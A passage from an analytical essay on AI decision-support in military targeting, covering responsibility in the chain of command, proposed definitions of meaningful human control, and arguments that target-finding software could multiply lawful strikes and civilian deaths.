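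The main objection to sharing responsibility more widely is that each person's share may be too small for them to care about. Rona calls the diffusion of responsibility a risk factor in itself. A force can reduce that risk by assigning each task to a named person. One officer would answer for the list of data sources, another for the age at which a record triggers an alert, and a third for telling operators what the system does not check. The commander would still answer for approving the strike.

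### Redefining human control

For years, campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend this demand to decision support, where a person is always present but may be unable to do much. Under their definition, people have control only if they can assess whether the machine's output is true, form an informed judgement of its recommendations, estimate the likely effects of acting on them, and reject them.

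They would do this through interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training in "reflective skepticism". They would prefer a treaty but would accept rules in national military manuals.

Their nuclear example shows why faster software may not give people more time to decide. If a warning system detects a missile launch four minutes sooner than human analysts would, but leaders then need five minutes to verify the warning, they have one minute less to decide than before. That loss would shrink or disappear if the system also made the evidence quicker to check.

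A critic could reply that this adds little, since Amoroso and colleagues themselves think existing law can already be read as requiring such control. Filler reports that the United States and some allies increasingly raise another objection, that commanders can exercise control in advance by deciding what a system may do and under what limits, and need not be able to interrupt every step. This argument is sensible for a missile defence battery with seconds to react, but much weaker for a list of buildings that planners have had for weeks.

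I think the new definition is useful because investigators would ask whether the person could realistically have refused, instead of just finding the signature. But "informed judgement" is as vague as the "sufficient" competence in British policy. To enforce the definition, a military would have to specify how many minutes a reviewer gets, which independent sources they can open, and how many errors they may miss in a test.

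### Lawful strikes in much larger numbers

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany raise a problem that more competent operators would not solve. The laws of war allow armed forces to attack military targets but do not require them to attack every one. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. If software finds far more targets, an army can come much closer to the maximum destruction the law allows, even if every approval is competent and lawful.

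In Shereshevsky's example, each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and each target is important enough to make that lawful. If software finds 50 targets a day instead of 100 a year, striking them all would raise expected civilian deaths from about 100 a year to more than 18,000. The rule of proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage for each attack, so the total would not make any of those strikes unlawful. The Lieber Institute's 2026 article adds that software can widen the range of people and objects that a force regards as targets, for instance by treating unusual movements as suspicious.

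Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and that armies fighting a hated enemy might cause as much destruction without the software. Allied bombers burned cities in the Second World War without a machine to list targets. Strikes also require aircraft and missiles. In the Iran campaign, American forces hit far fewer targets a day than Maven could reportedly process, so something other than the supply of targets must have limited the attacks. The objection is strongest for a force with plenty of weapons and few constraints on using them.

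Shereshevsky and Shany discuss one remedy, a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on decision support. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that states would struggle to define "high-value", and that defenders might respond by placing more of their fighters among civilians. The rule would also give armies a reason to deny that software had helped choose a target.

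Political leaders, more than operators, should answer for the size of a campaign. They could start by publishing how many targets their systems proposed, how many their forces struck, and how many civilian deaths planners expected in total. A parliament could then ask why so many strikes were necessary, even if each one was legal.
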